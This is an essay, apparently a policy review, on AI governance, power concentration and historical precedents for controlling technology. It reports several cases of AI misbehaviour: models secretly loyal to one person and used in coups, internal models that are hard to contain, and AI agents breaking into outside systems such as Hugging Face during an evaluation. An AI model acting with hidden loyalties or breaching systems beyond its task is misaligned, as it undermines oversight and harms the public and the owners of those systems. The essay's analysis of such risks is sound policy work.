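A handful of companies develop the strongest AI models. Their small number makes it easier for them to agree on limits, but it also means that someone could abuse power with the cooperation of very few people.

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to an agreed limit, whatever the others do. With six developers, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. With sixty, it is about 5 per cent.

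Now suppose a president wants to use AI to rig an election, and each of six developers independently has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to help. If the plan needs all six, the chance that they all agree is less than 2 per cent. If it needs only one, the chance that at least one agrees is more than 98 per cent. Having more developers therefore protects the public only when each of them can block the abuse.

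### A state that is too strong or too weak

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. AGI could help a government watch and control its citizens until the state became a "despotic Leviathan". If private groups adopted AGI faster than governments did, the state could become an "absent Leviathan", too weak to enforce its laws.

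They expect some of the change to come through officials' everyday decisions. AI agents could check licensing rules, case law and outside data at the same time, leaving a human administrator to approve or reject the result. This might make government fairer. The IRS audits many low-income people who claim the earned income tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to process. A more capable system could also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

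But officials also use their discretion to be lenient. Police often ignore drivers who roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, yet in 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall software that let its cars do this. Automated officials could enforce every minor rule this strictly, which is the "perfect enforcement" that Zittrain feared. Nobody can punish an AI system the way they can punish an official. And if many agencies used the same model, it could make the same mistake in all of them.

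A government agency could replace its departments with a single AI system that copies itself whenever there is more work. Bullock and colleagues warn that a few people at the top would then make the decisions, unless the designers deliberately spread control.

Citizens might have "digital twins", AI models of themselves that respond to consultations or even vote for them. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that was right 99 per cent of the time could reasonably stand in for someone too busy to take part. But errors in 1 per cent of votes could decide a close election if they all favoured the same party, and whoever trained the twins could choose which party benefited.

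The same technology could lead to an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern. Billions of AI agents working for private users could create financial structures and false identities faster than regulators could trace them. Organisations run largely by AI could outcompete public agencies, and violent groups could use AI to coordinate an insurgency. The paper's remedies include technology that protects privacy, human oversight of automated agencies, and local trials before wider use.

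The paper doesn't estimate which outcome is more likely, and it mentions concentrated markets only briefly. It also leaves out a mixture of the two outcomes, which seems at least as plausible as either one. A government could come to depend on a few companies whose models it can't evaluate, while ordinary citizens have little influence over the government or the companies.

### When nobody is left to refuse

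Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within hours, lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law. The court that later removed Yoon attributed this partly to citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems did these people's work, a small group might seize power without persuading anyone else, even in an established democracy. According to the report, published by the research organisation Forethought, heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to try.

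Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

- Leaders could build an AI workforce that is openly loyal to them personally and not to the law or the institution.
- Someone could hide a loyalty in a model during its development, so that it appears to serve everyone but secretly serves one person.
- A few people could keep to themselves AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking.

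They propose a safeguard for each. Developers should set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Human staff can be a poor safeguard against illegal orders, since soldiers have carried out many coups and massacres. A model trained to refuse such orders might be more reliable than a frightened conscript. This is a good reason to train models to refuse, but the safeguard works only if the people giving the orders can't change the model. A company can update every copy of a model at once, far faster than a commander could change the consciences of thousands of soldiers. It therefore matters a great deal who can approve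 an update and whether outsiders can see what it changed.

Buying AI systems from several suppliers is a check on an army only if several systems must agree before an important action goes ahead. If the army can send an order to whichever system will accept it, a refusal by one supplier achieves little.

### Models that stay inside the company

Exclusive access is the danger closest to what companies already do. In November 2026 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

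Keeping a model internal stops criminals from using it through the company's public service. But it also gives the company's staff a capability nobody else has, and rules that apply only to released models would not cover it. Someone could still steal the model, or it could cause harm from inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

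Employees who object are a valuable check, but a weak one if managers can ignore them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. He also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier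 model for research on making AI more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the essay follows one from September that called for a slowdown.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no incident prompted the delay. A commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

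Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors haven't stopped. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and doesn't count the benefit of better security, which could matter a great deal if someone tries to steal the finished model.

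In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

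Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The disagreement depends largely on how long it would take to make very capable AI safe. A country with a modest lead can spend an extra year or two on safety alone without falling behind, but no existing lead is long enough if the work takes a decade.

Whichever of them is right, Anthropic chose this delay itself and can end it when it likes. Amodei proposes legislation that would give outsiders more power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles:

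1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Developers must test the models and have them audited.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.
5. Developers pace their progress at the frontier.

The embedded evaluators would do the most to address exclusive access, because they could examine models that the company never releases.

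### When safety cooperation looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

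Public statements that a slowdown would be wise are much weaker evidence of a cartel than a private deal on release dates. But the subscribers' underlying worry is reasonable. If four companies could meet in private and call any delay a safety measure, they could also use those meetings to keep prices high or shut out a new competitor.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on this in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reduce the legal risk of sharing information about dangerous behaviour in companies' models, though it might not protect an agreement to stop training. A law that required every developer to meet the same safety standard would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among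 themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on AI development. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord, called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), is not a law. It asks each company to adopt internal controls, hire an external auditor, and set up a board committee to read the audit reports.

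The steps are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", and the accord says it may make sense to write them into law over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each will form an internal team and hire an auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and by 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for its internal controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

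The dates make the accord more useful because the public will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, though it will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law sets out what those auditors must do, and regulators can punish them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers.

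The government's task force on the accord does not fully solve this problem. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence and answers to the president. Davidson and colleagues want others to be able to restrain heads of state too, whoever holds the office, so Congress or an independent regulator would be a better check.

### Three international proposals

Governments outside the United States made several proposals in November 2026. The table compares them with the White House accord.

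| Initiative | Who has joined | What binds them | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies and the president | A voluntary promise | Auditors hired by the companies, and board committees |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | A declaration with no deadlines or common limits on risk | Outside testers "where appropriate" |
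| UN Secretary-General's request | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Independent oversight, if countries agree to it |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet; Britain will propose it to the G20 | Nothing yet | Independent checks, if countries agree to them |

The Paris Call of 9 November also promises shared alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, but OpenAI and Anthropic did, so the declaration still covers two of the companies with the strongest models. But the phrase "where appropriate" doesn't specify who decides when a test is appropriate, and a company under commercial pressure may decide that it isn't.

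Two weeks later António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be very fast for international diplomacy. By comparison, the working group on biological weapons was still negotiating its report after four years.

*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a better place than Paris to reach the main developers. However, its declarations are not legally binding, and members usually adopt them by consensus, so either country could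 weaken the text. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain would have more influence if it had already accepted the same rules at home.

An agreement between only the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers and involve far fewer negotiators. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Trump showed little interest in going further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said, as Rugaber and colleagues report. American leaders were similarly reluctant to give up their lead in nuclear weapons in 1946, although they had a monopoly then and today's lead in AI is much smaller. Even if the two countries agreed, everyone else would have to live with limits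 they had no part in setting.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. Nuclear history partly supports this, since governments tightened the rules after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and of the Khan network.

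Recent events are less encouraging. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Basu describes the White House accord, one page of voluntary steps, as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The incident may have been too mild to change governments' minds. If so, relying on a crisis to produce a treaty is dangerous, because a disaster big enough to do so might also be irreversible.

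A crisis also leaves little time to design good rules, so governments tend to use whatever powers are available, and they may keep them afterward. Egypt declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Sadat in 1981 and did not end it until 2012. France ended its state of emergency about two years after the 2015 Paris attacks, but wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. After an AI disaster, a government might take over the leading companies' models or monitor everyone who rents a large number of chips. Either measure could be sensible for a few months, but it would also give that government the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. If AI did the monitoring, fewer officials would be in a position to object.

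Legislators can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what an emergency allows and when it ends. A power that expires unless renewed is easier to remove than one that lasts until repealed. The expiry date on the European Union's temporary message-scanning law, for example, gave the European Parliament a chance to bargain for an exception for end-to-end encrypted messages.

### Wide distribution or tight custody

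If exclusive access is dangerous, one remedy is to give powerful models to as many people as possible. A general or chief executive could not easily gain a decisive advantage from AI that everyone else had too. Citizens could use the models to check official claims and find security flaws, and smaller countries would not have to depend on American or Chinese companies.

The best reply to the case for publishing the weights is that one person with bad intentions is enough to cause some harms. If a model could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, millions of responsible users would not cancel out the one who did it, and nobody could recall the published weights. Wide distribution also spreads power less evenly than it appears, because governments and big companies can run far more copies of a model than an individual can. Publishing the weights could therefore give a terrorist the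 model's full help while giving citizens only a modest counterweight to a powerful state.

Supporters of tight custody would keep the strongest models in a few well-guarded places. A developer could then monitor how people use a model, correct its faults, and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. Even a few months' lead could help if security teams used it to fix important software before criminals had a similar model.

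But restricting access to the strongest models does not protect people from those who control them. The secrecy that keeps thieves out can also keep out inspectors, journalists and legislators. The protection from criminals is also temporary, since according to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. When that lead runs out, criminals could have access to similar models while a few people still control the strongest ones.

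The case for custody seems stronger for models that could help kill large numbers of people, because a mistaken release is permanent, while a company can loosen custody later. For almost everything else, the case for distribution is stronger. Developers could also keep the weights in a few secure data centres and let courts, legislatures, opposition parties and independent researchers use the most capable systems. But a company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily, so these users would need a legal right to it, which neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call gives them.

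## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares twelve attempts to govern a technology or prepare to govern one. Every rating is a judgement, and another reader of the same history could reasonably change several of them.

| Case | Stage of development | Who controls it | Chokepoint | Distinguish-ability | Integration | Coordination achieved | Nearer failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
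| Long-range missiles, 1972 | Mature | Two states | None used | High | Low | Binding limits, now expired | Too little governability |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–89 | Maturing | Two states | None | Low | High | None | Too little |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | New | One state | Uranium | Low | Low | None | Too little |
| Nuclear weapons under the 1968 treaty | Mature | Five recognised states, four others | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Low | Low | Binding treaty with inspectors | Some of both |
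| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | New | A few laboratories | Skills and public money | Low | Low | Voluntary pause, then funding rules | Neither |
| Mirror life | Not yet built | A few funders | Research money | Uncertain | Low | Statements and some refusals to fund | Too little, if research continues |
| Biological weapons since 1972 | Maturing | Many states and companies | None | Low | High | Binding ban without inspectors | Too little |
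| DNA made to order | Mature | Commercial suppliers | The suppliers | Low | High | Partial national rules | Too little |
| Encryption in the 1990s | Spreading fast | Anyone with a copy | None for the program itself | Low | High | National export rules, later relaxed | Disputed |
| The internet inside one country | Mature | One government, through many companies | Gateways and local companies | Low | High | Shared addresses, no common rule on content | Too much |
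| AI training | Changing fast | A few companies and states | Advanced chips | Low | High | Export controls, no joint limit | Too little |
| The strongest AI models | Changing fast | A handful of companies | Weights and data centres | Low | High | Voluntary promises | Both |

The two binding agreements that states could check fairly well, on missiles and on nuclear material, both concern technologies with low integration. Low integration was not enough by itself, because atomic energy also had it in 1946. It may not be necessary either, since chemical weapons, which are not in the table, have working inspections even though civilian chemistry is widespread.

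### Why age is a poor guide

Missiles became easier to limit as they matured and spacecraft became harder, so a technology's age predicts little by itself.

A more useful distinction than age comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, in which Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any moment, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. The cost of building the best AI model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular model falls quickly after someone has built it. Toner compares this to atomic bombs that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end by watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

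Synthetic DNA and AI training have both become much cheaper, so they need controls that someone keeps revising, even if the first version works well. Nuclear weapons haven't changed in this way, so inspectors can still use 8 kilograms of plutonium as a threshold.

The distinction also affects what AI chip controls can achieve. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit how many organisations can build the largest clusters. Export controls could therefore slow a rival state while doing almost nothing to stop terrorists.

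Falling costs don't explain the failure to govern anti-satellite weapons, since spacecraft stayed expensive. As a technology matures, at least two separate changes seem to affect whether it can be governed: how much of a scarce input is needed to cause harm, and how far the military and civilian versions diverge.

### Few owners can act quickly

Governments can control a technology quickly when only a few companies hold it. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models at the time, and within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. No government could have withdrawn a model whose weights were already on thousands of hard drives. But the shutdown went further than the order, because Americans lost access too.

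When a technology depends on a scarce material or a few points of control, governing it can be practical and fast, which helps censors as well as inspectors. Nuclear inspection was practical because bomb material was scarce. Researchers could repair much of the DNA industry's defences within months because the industry relied on a few screening programs. Iran's government could cut off its population from the internet because the traffic passed through companies it controlled.

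The evidence is mixed on whether concentration also frees owners from restraint. The United States would not give up its atomic monopoly first, the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their weapons, and Iran's officials were not accountable to the people they disconnected from the internet. But the scientists who could move genes between species stopped voluntarily, and the United States gave up its oversight of the internet's address list.

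The owners who accepted restraint had less to lose. The biologists stood to lose a few months, and Washington a power it could hardly have used. Owners seem to resist limits most when their control gives them a lasting advantage over people who can't retaliate. What they would lose by sharing control is a better guide to whether they will accept limits than the number of owners.

### Being able to check and wanting to agree

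Coordination depends on whether governments can check compliance with limits and whether they want limits, and the cases include every combination of the two. In 1972 the superpowers could check missile limits and wanted them. In 2026 they could still check such limits but let the last treaty expire. Many governments wanted a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and signed one they couldn't check, and the Soviet Union broke it. When the Reagan administration turned down limits on anti-satellite weapons, it doubted they could be checked and had its own plans for weapons in space.

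Better monitoring therefore helps only governments that are willing to consider a limit. It may make some of them more willing, since a state that expects to catch cheats has less to fear from signing. But rivals may need some trust already before they can share some of the tools that could build more of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex a safety technology was, the more its transfer required close technical work and trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

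Parity is similarly complicated, because it may make an agreement easier to reach but the race more dangerous until then. Rivals of equal strength give up less by accepting a common limit, which helped the missile talks. But Hatz also reports a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the same model, spending on safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

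### Two pairs of cases

No two cases differ in only one way, but two pairs come close enough to be useful.

The talks on missiles and on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s involved the same two governments and leaders, with much the same fears, yet only the missile talks produced a treaty. The main difference was how each technology had matured, which determined what the other side could check. The comparison is imperfect because the weapons also differed in military value.

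The failed plan of 1946 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 concerned the same technology. Both relied on the scarcity of bomb material, and inspectors had the same trouble telling civilian from military work. The biggest change was in who had the bomb. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping the bomb from spreading further.

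This is persuasive, but the 1968 treaty also required much less of the superpowers, since it let them keep their arsenals. A plan as demanding as the 1946 plan might have failed in 1968 too.

The pairs suggest that all three conditions are needed, and that strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. Scarce uranium was a great advantage in 1946, but nobody could use it while the two governments wanted incompatible things. Two decades later the same scarcity supported an inspection system. In the anti-satellite talks, the Carter administration said it wanted a ban, but this achieved little because the administration could not find a way to verify one.

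This also explains why lists of favourable features can mislead. AI's narrow chip supply chain could help with collective governance, but unless rivals agree to use it for restraint, it mainly gives whoever controls it leverage over the others.

### What so few cases can prove

Three conditions, each either strong or weak, can combine in eight ways. Adding distinguishability and integration raises that to 32, but the table has only twelve cases, so few that almost any explanation could fit them. Three of these (mirror life and the two on AI) have no outcome yet, so they are applications of the idea and can't count as evidence for it.

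The cases also influenced one another. The drafters of the 1968 treaty knew why the 1946 plan had failed, and many proposals for governing AI copy nuclear inspection. The United States is a leading participant in most of the cases, so a pattern across them could partly reflect American politics.

Hindsight affects these ratings, as it did Vaynman and Volpe's scores. In a stricter test, people who don't know the outcome would try to predict it from documents written at the time.

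The choice of cases probably exaggerates conflict. Historians return to the atomic bomb because it was frightening and the negotiations were dramatic. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* starts with the founding of the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865 and notes that every major technology since has prompted calls for new international laws and organisations. Most people have never heard of the telegraph agreement because it worked. Including more cases like it would raise the success rate, but governments had little reason to cheat on that agreement because they all gained from connected telegraph lines.

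Forgotten cases of dangerous technology would be more informative than well-known ones. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind soldiers permanently, before armies had deployed them on any scale. The ban attracts little attention because the weapons never became common. Nobody can say whether the ban kept them from becoming common or armies found better uses for lasers.

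That uncertainty affects every treaty in the table. The biological weapons ban was in force throughout the Soviet programme, so we can infer little about its effect from its existence. Restraint can also exist without a treaty. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers have never signed an agreement among themselves that forbids it. Controlled experiments are impossible, so the best substitute is to compare what governments did with what they would probably have done otherwise, which is always partly a guess.

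### What researchers use nuclear history for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI. They fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, security and strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics usually object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different, since AI is a general-purpose technology made mostly by private companies and its software is hard to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that researchers use the comparison in three ways that don't depend on close similarity.

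People working on AI governance use nuclear history in three ways. The first is as a source of concepts. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable a rival's AI infrastructure. The second is as a warning. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that a company could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work just before it built very powerful AI. The third is to make radical ideas easier to discuss. American officials proposed international ownership of uranium in 1946, so a proposal for international control of AI chips has some precedent.

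This is a sensible defence of reading nuclear history, but the review can't show that reading it does more good than harm. The review included only works that use the nuclear precedent to make recommendations about AI, so it probably left out people who found the comparison useless. The third use carries a particular risk, because citing a failed precedent can make a bold plan seem more respectable.

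*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The comparison still attracts interest, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting on applying nuclear lessons to AI.

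The right precedent may depend on the kind of AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. For AI with minimal risks, he suggests the looser model of the internet. For AI that is both accessible and potentially very dangerous, he prefers the model of genetic engineering and advises caution about copying the rules on encryption.

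The same AI capability can move between these categories as training gets cheaper. The nuclear precedent would then no longer fit, and the genetic engineering one might not either, because the 1974 pause depended on a small number of skilled laboratories.

### Technologies with no stable rule

The window idea assumes that some level of control would work, even if nobody has found it. Kusnezov and Jones (2017), in *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?*, doubt that any level would work for technologies that many people can use, such as hacking tools and gene editing.

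One argument about treaties uses the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant could do better by changing strategy alone. According to this argument, a lasting treaty works because its members have found an equilibrium that already existed. Negotiators can't create one, so if a technology has no equilibrium, diplomatic skill won't produce a stable agreement.

To see when this might happen, they use a model in which many players learn from experience. It has three important quantities. The number of players is p. The rate at which they forget past results is α, between 0 and 1. The last, β, measures how strongly they favour strategies that have succeeded before. With many players and many strategies, behaviour settles down only if roughly

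α / β ≥ √p.

If players too strongly prefer the strategies that have worked for them, the game is chaotic, and they keep changing strategies without ever reaching an equilibrium. If α, the rate at which players forget past results, is 0.1, then β, the strength of that preference, must be no more than 0.01 with 100 players and no more than 0.001 with 10,000. A regulator would have to make people almost indifferent between their options, either by making every option equally risky or by persuading nearly everyone to follow ethical norms. Kusnezov and Jones expect hackers, however, to have good memories and a strong preference for what works.

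This explains why cybersecurity rules can keep changing without ever seeming to settle, which the window idea accounts for poorly. It also suggests that adding participants can change the nature of a problem as well as its size.

The mathematical support for the conclusion is weaker than it appears. If players remember well and strongly prefer success, α / β is far below 1, so the condition fails for any number of players. The formula alone can't explain why the Cold War was stable and hacking isn't. Kusnezov and Jones explain the difference by relying on a separate observation that games with few players are usually not chaotic. The model also gives players essentially random rewards, but laws and businesses shape real rewards.

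A regulator can also reduce the number of parties it has to oversee by focusing on companies rather than individual users. Millions of people could misuse synthetic DNA, but far fewer companies sell it. China's internet has hundreds of millions of users, and the state controls it mainly through companies. A rule can be useful even if it doesn't produce an equilibrium. Locks and arrests reduce burglary, although police never reach a stable settlement with burglars.

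### Windows that reopen

The chance to govern a technology often comes more than once, though the word "window" can suggest otherwise. The missile talks succeeded eight years after they first failed, and nuclear rules became stricter after the scandals over Iraq and the Khan network.

A shock seems better at getting governments to discuss a proposal than at getting rivals to accept it. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a time when proposals that would normally have seemed naive received serious attention. But the shock of Hiroshima did not make either side willing to go first.

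New monitoring methods may be a more dependable way to reopen a window, since they don't require a disaster. Mauricio Baker, in a study that Hatz cites, argues that governments could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, but they would have to focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) traces technological upheavals from writing and the printing press to nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds that societies eventually absorbed each one through new norms and institutions. He expects most of AI's effects to be governable, though he allows that its worst risks might be an exception.

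This account explains recovery better than the window idea does, and it is a useful warning against declaring any technology permanently out of control. But saying that societies "eventually" absorb a change can hide how much was lost first. Makrehchi counts the exchange of plants, animals and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages as a change that states and markets absorbed. Those diseases killed a large share of the people already living in the Americas, and most of their institutions did not survive. There is also a selection effect, since an upheaval that left nobody to write its history would be missing from the record.

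Whether a window can reopen depends on why it closed. Barnett's ratings of AI pathways suggest that governments can reverse a political refusal much more easily than the spread of knowledge or files.

### Resilience instead of control

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question whether control should be the main aim. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defence, centred on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected defence today. Kapoor and Narayanan had already made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

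The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives the fullest argument against trying to prevent the spread of AI. It argues that this policy relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it. The damage would be worse if a society had neglected its other defences. The paper also warns that keeping dangerous capabilities scarce could threaten liberty, since it could require limits on published models, government approval for each release, and perhaps restrictions on where researchers may travel.

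Computer security is their best example. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by writing safer software, fixing flaws faster and paying people who reported them, while governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws automatically have long outperformed unaided humans. Anyone could download these programs, but they became standard tools for defenders.

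Encryption and much hacking software are good evidence that a dangerous capability can spread without causing lasting disaster. The window idea would have implied that these tools were too hard to control and would lead to the worst outcome. Resilience explains why they turned out to be tolerable. It lowers R, the control needed to prevent the harm, in the inequality R ≤ C ≤ T, which may be safer than raising C.

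But resilience and control are harder to separate than the debate implies. Kapoor and Narayanan count better screening of DNA orders as a resilience measure, although screening works by controlling a chokepoint. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a plan for American biosecurity, classifies screening under prevention and combines it with detection, attribution, emergency response and resilience.

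Control can also give people time to build resilience. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for adaptation because limits on development and distribution become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also block beneficial uses. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She supports limited efforts to lengthen it, such as delaying the release of new models, as long as people use the delay to prepare.

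The length of the buffer depends on how quickly costs fall. If a capability costs A dollars to train at first and becomes widely available when it costs B, and the cost falls by a factor of h every year, the buffer lasts

ln(A / B) / ln(h) years.

Suppose, for illustration, that A is $100 million and B is $10,000. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips deliver 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, h is 7.8 and the buffer lasts about four and a half years. That might be enough time to improve hospitals' computer security. But the buffer shrinks to three months if a competitor publishes the weights of a similar model by then.

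Toner accepts that this may be too short, and that several new threats could arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would help if AI systems escaped human control.

Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which they think the American government handles badly. Issuing an order to a few AI companies is much easier. A state too weak to enforce a treaty may also be too weak to prepare its hospitals and power grids, so governments that have failed to control a technology may struggle to fall back on resilience.

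It also works only where recovery is possible. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, but nobody could restore ecosystems after an uncontrolled spread of mirror bacteria. Better defences against criminals also do little to restrain a government that can disconnect its whole population. Citizens need courts, elections and other ways to resist it.
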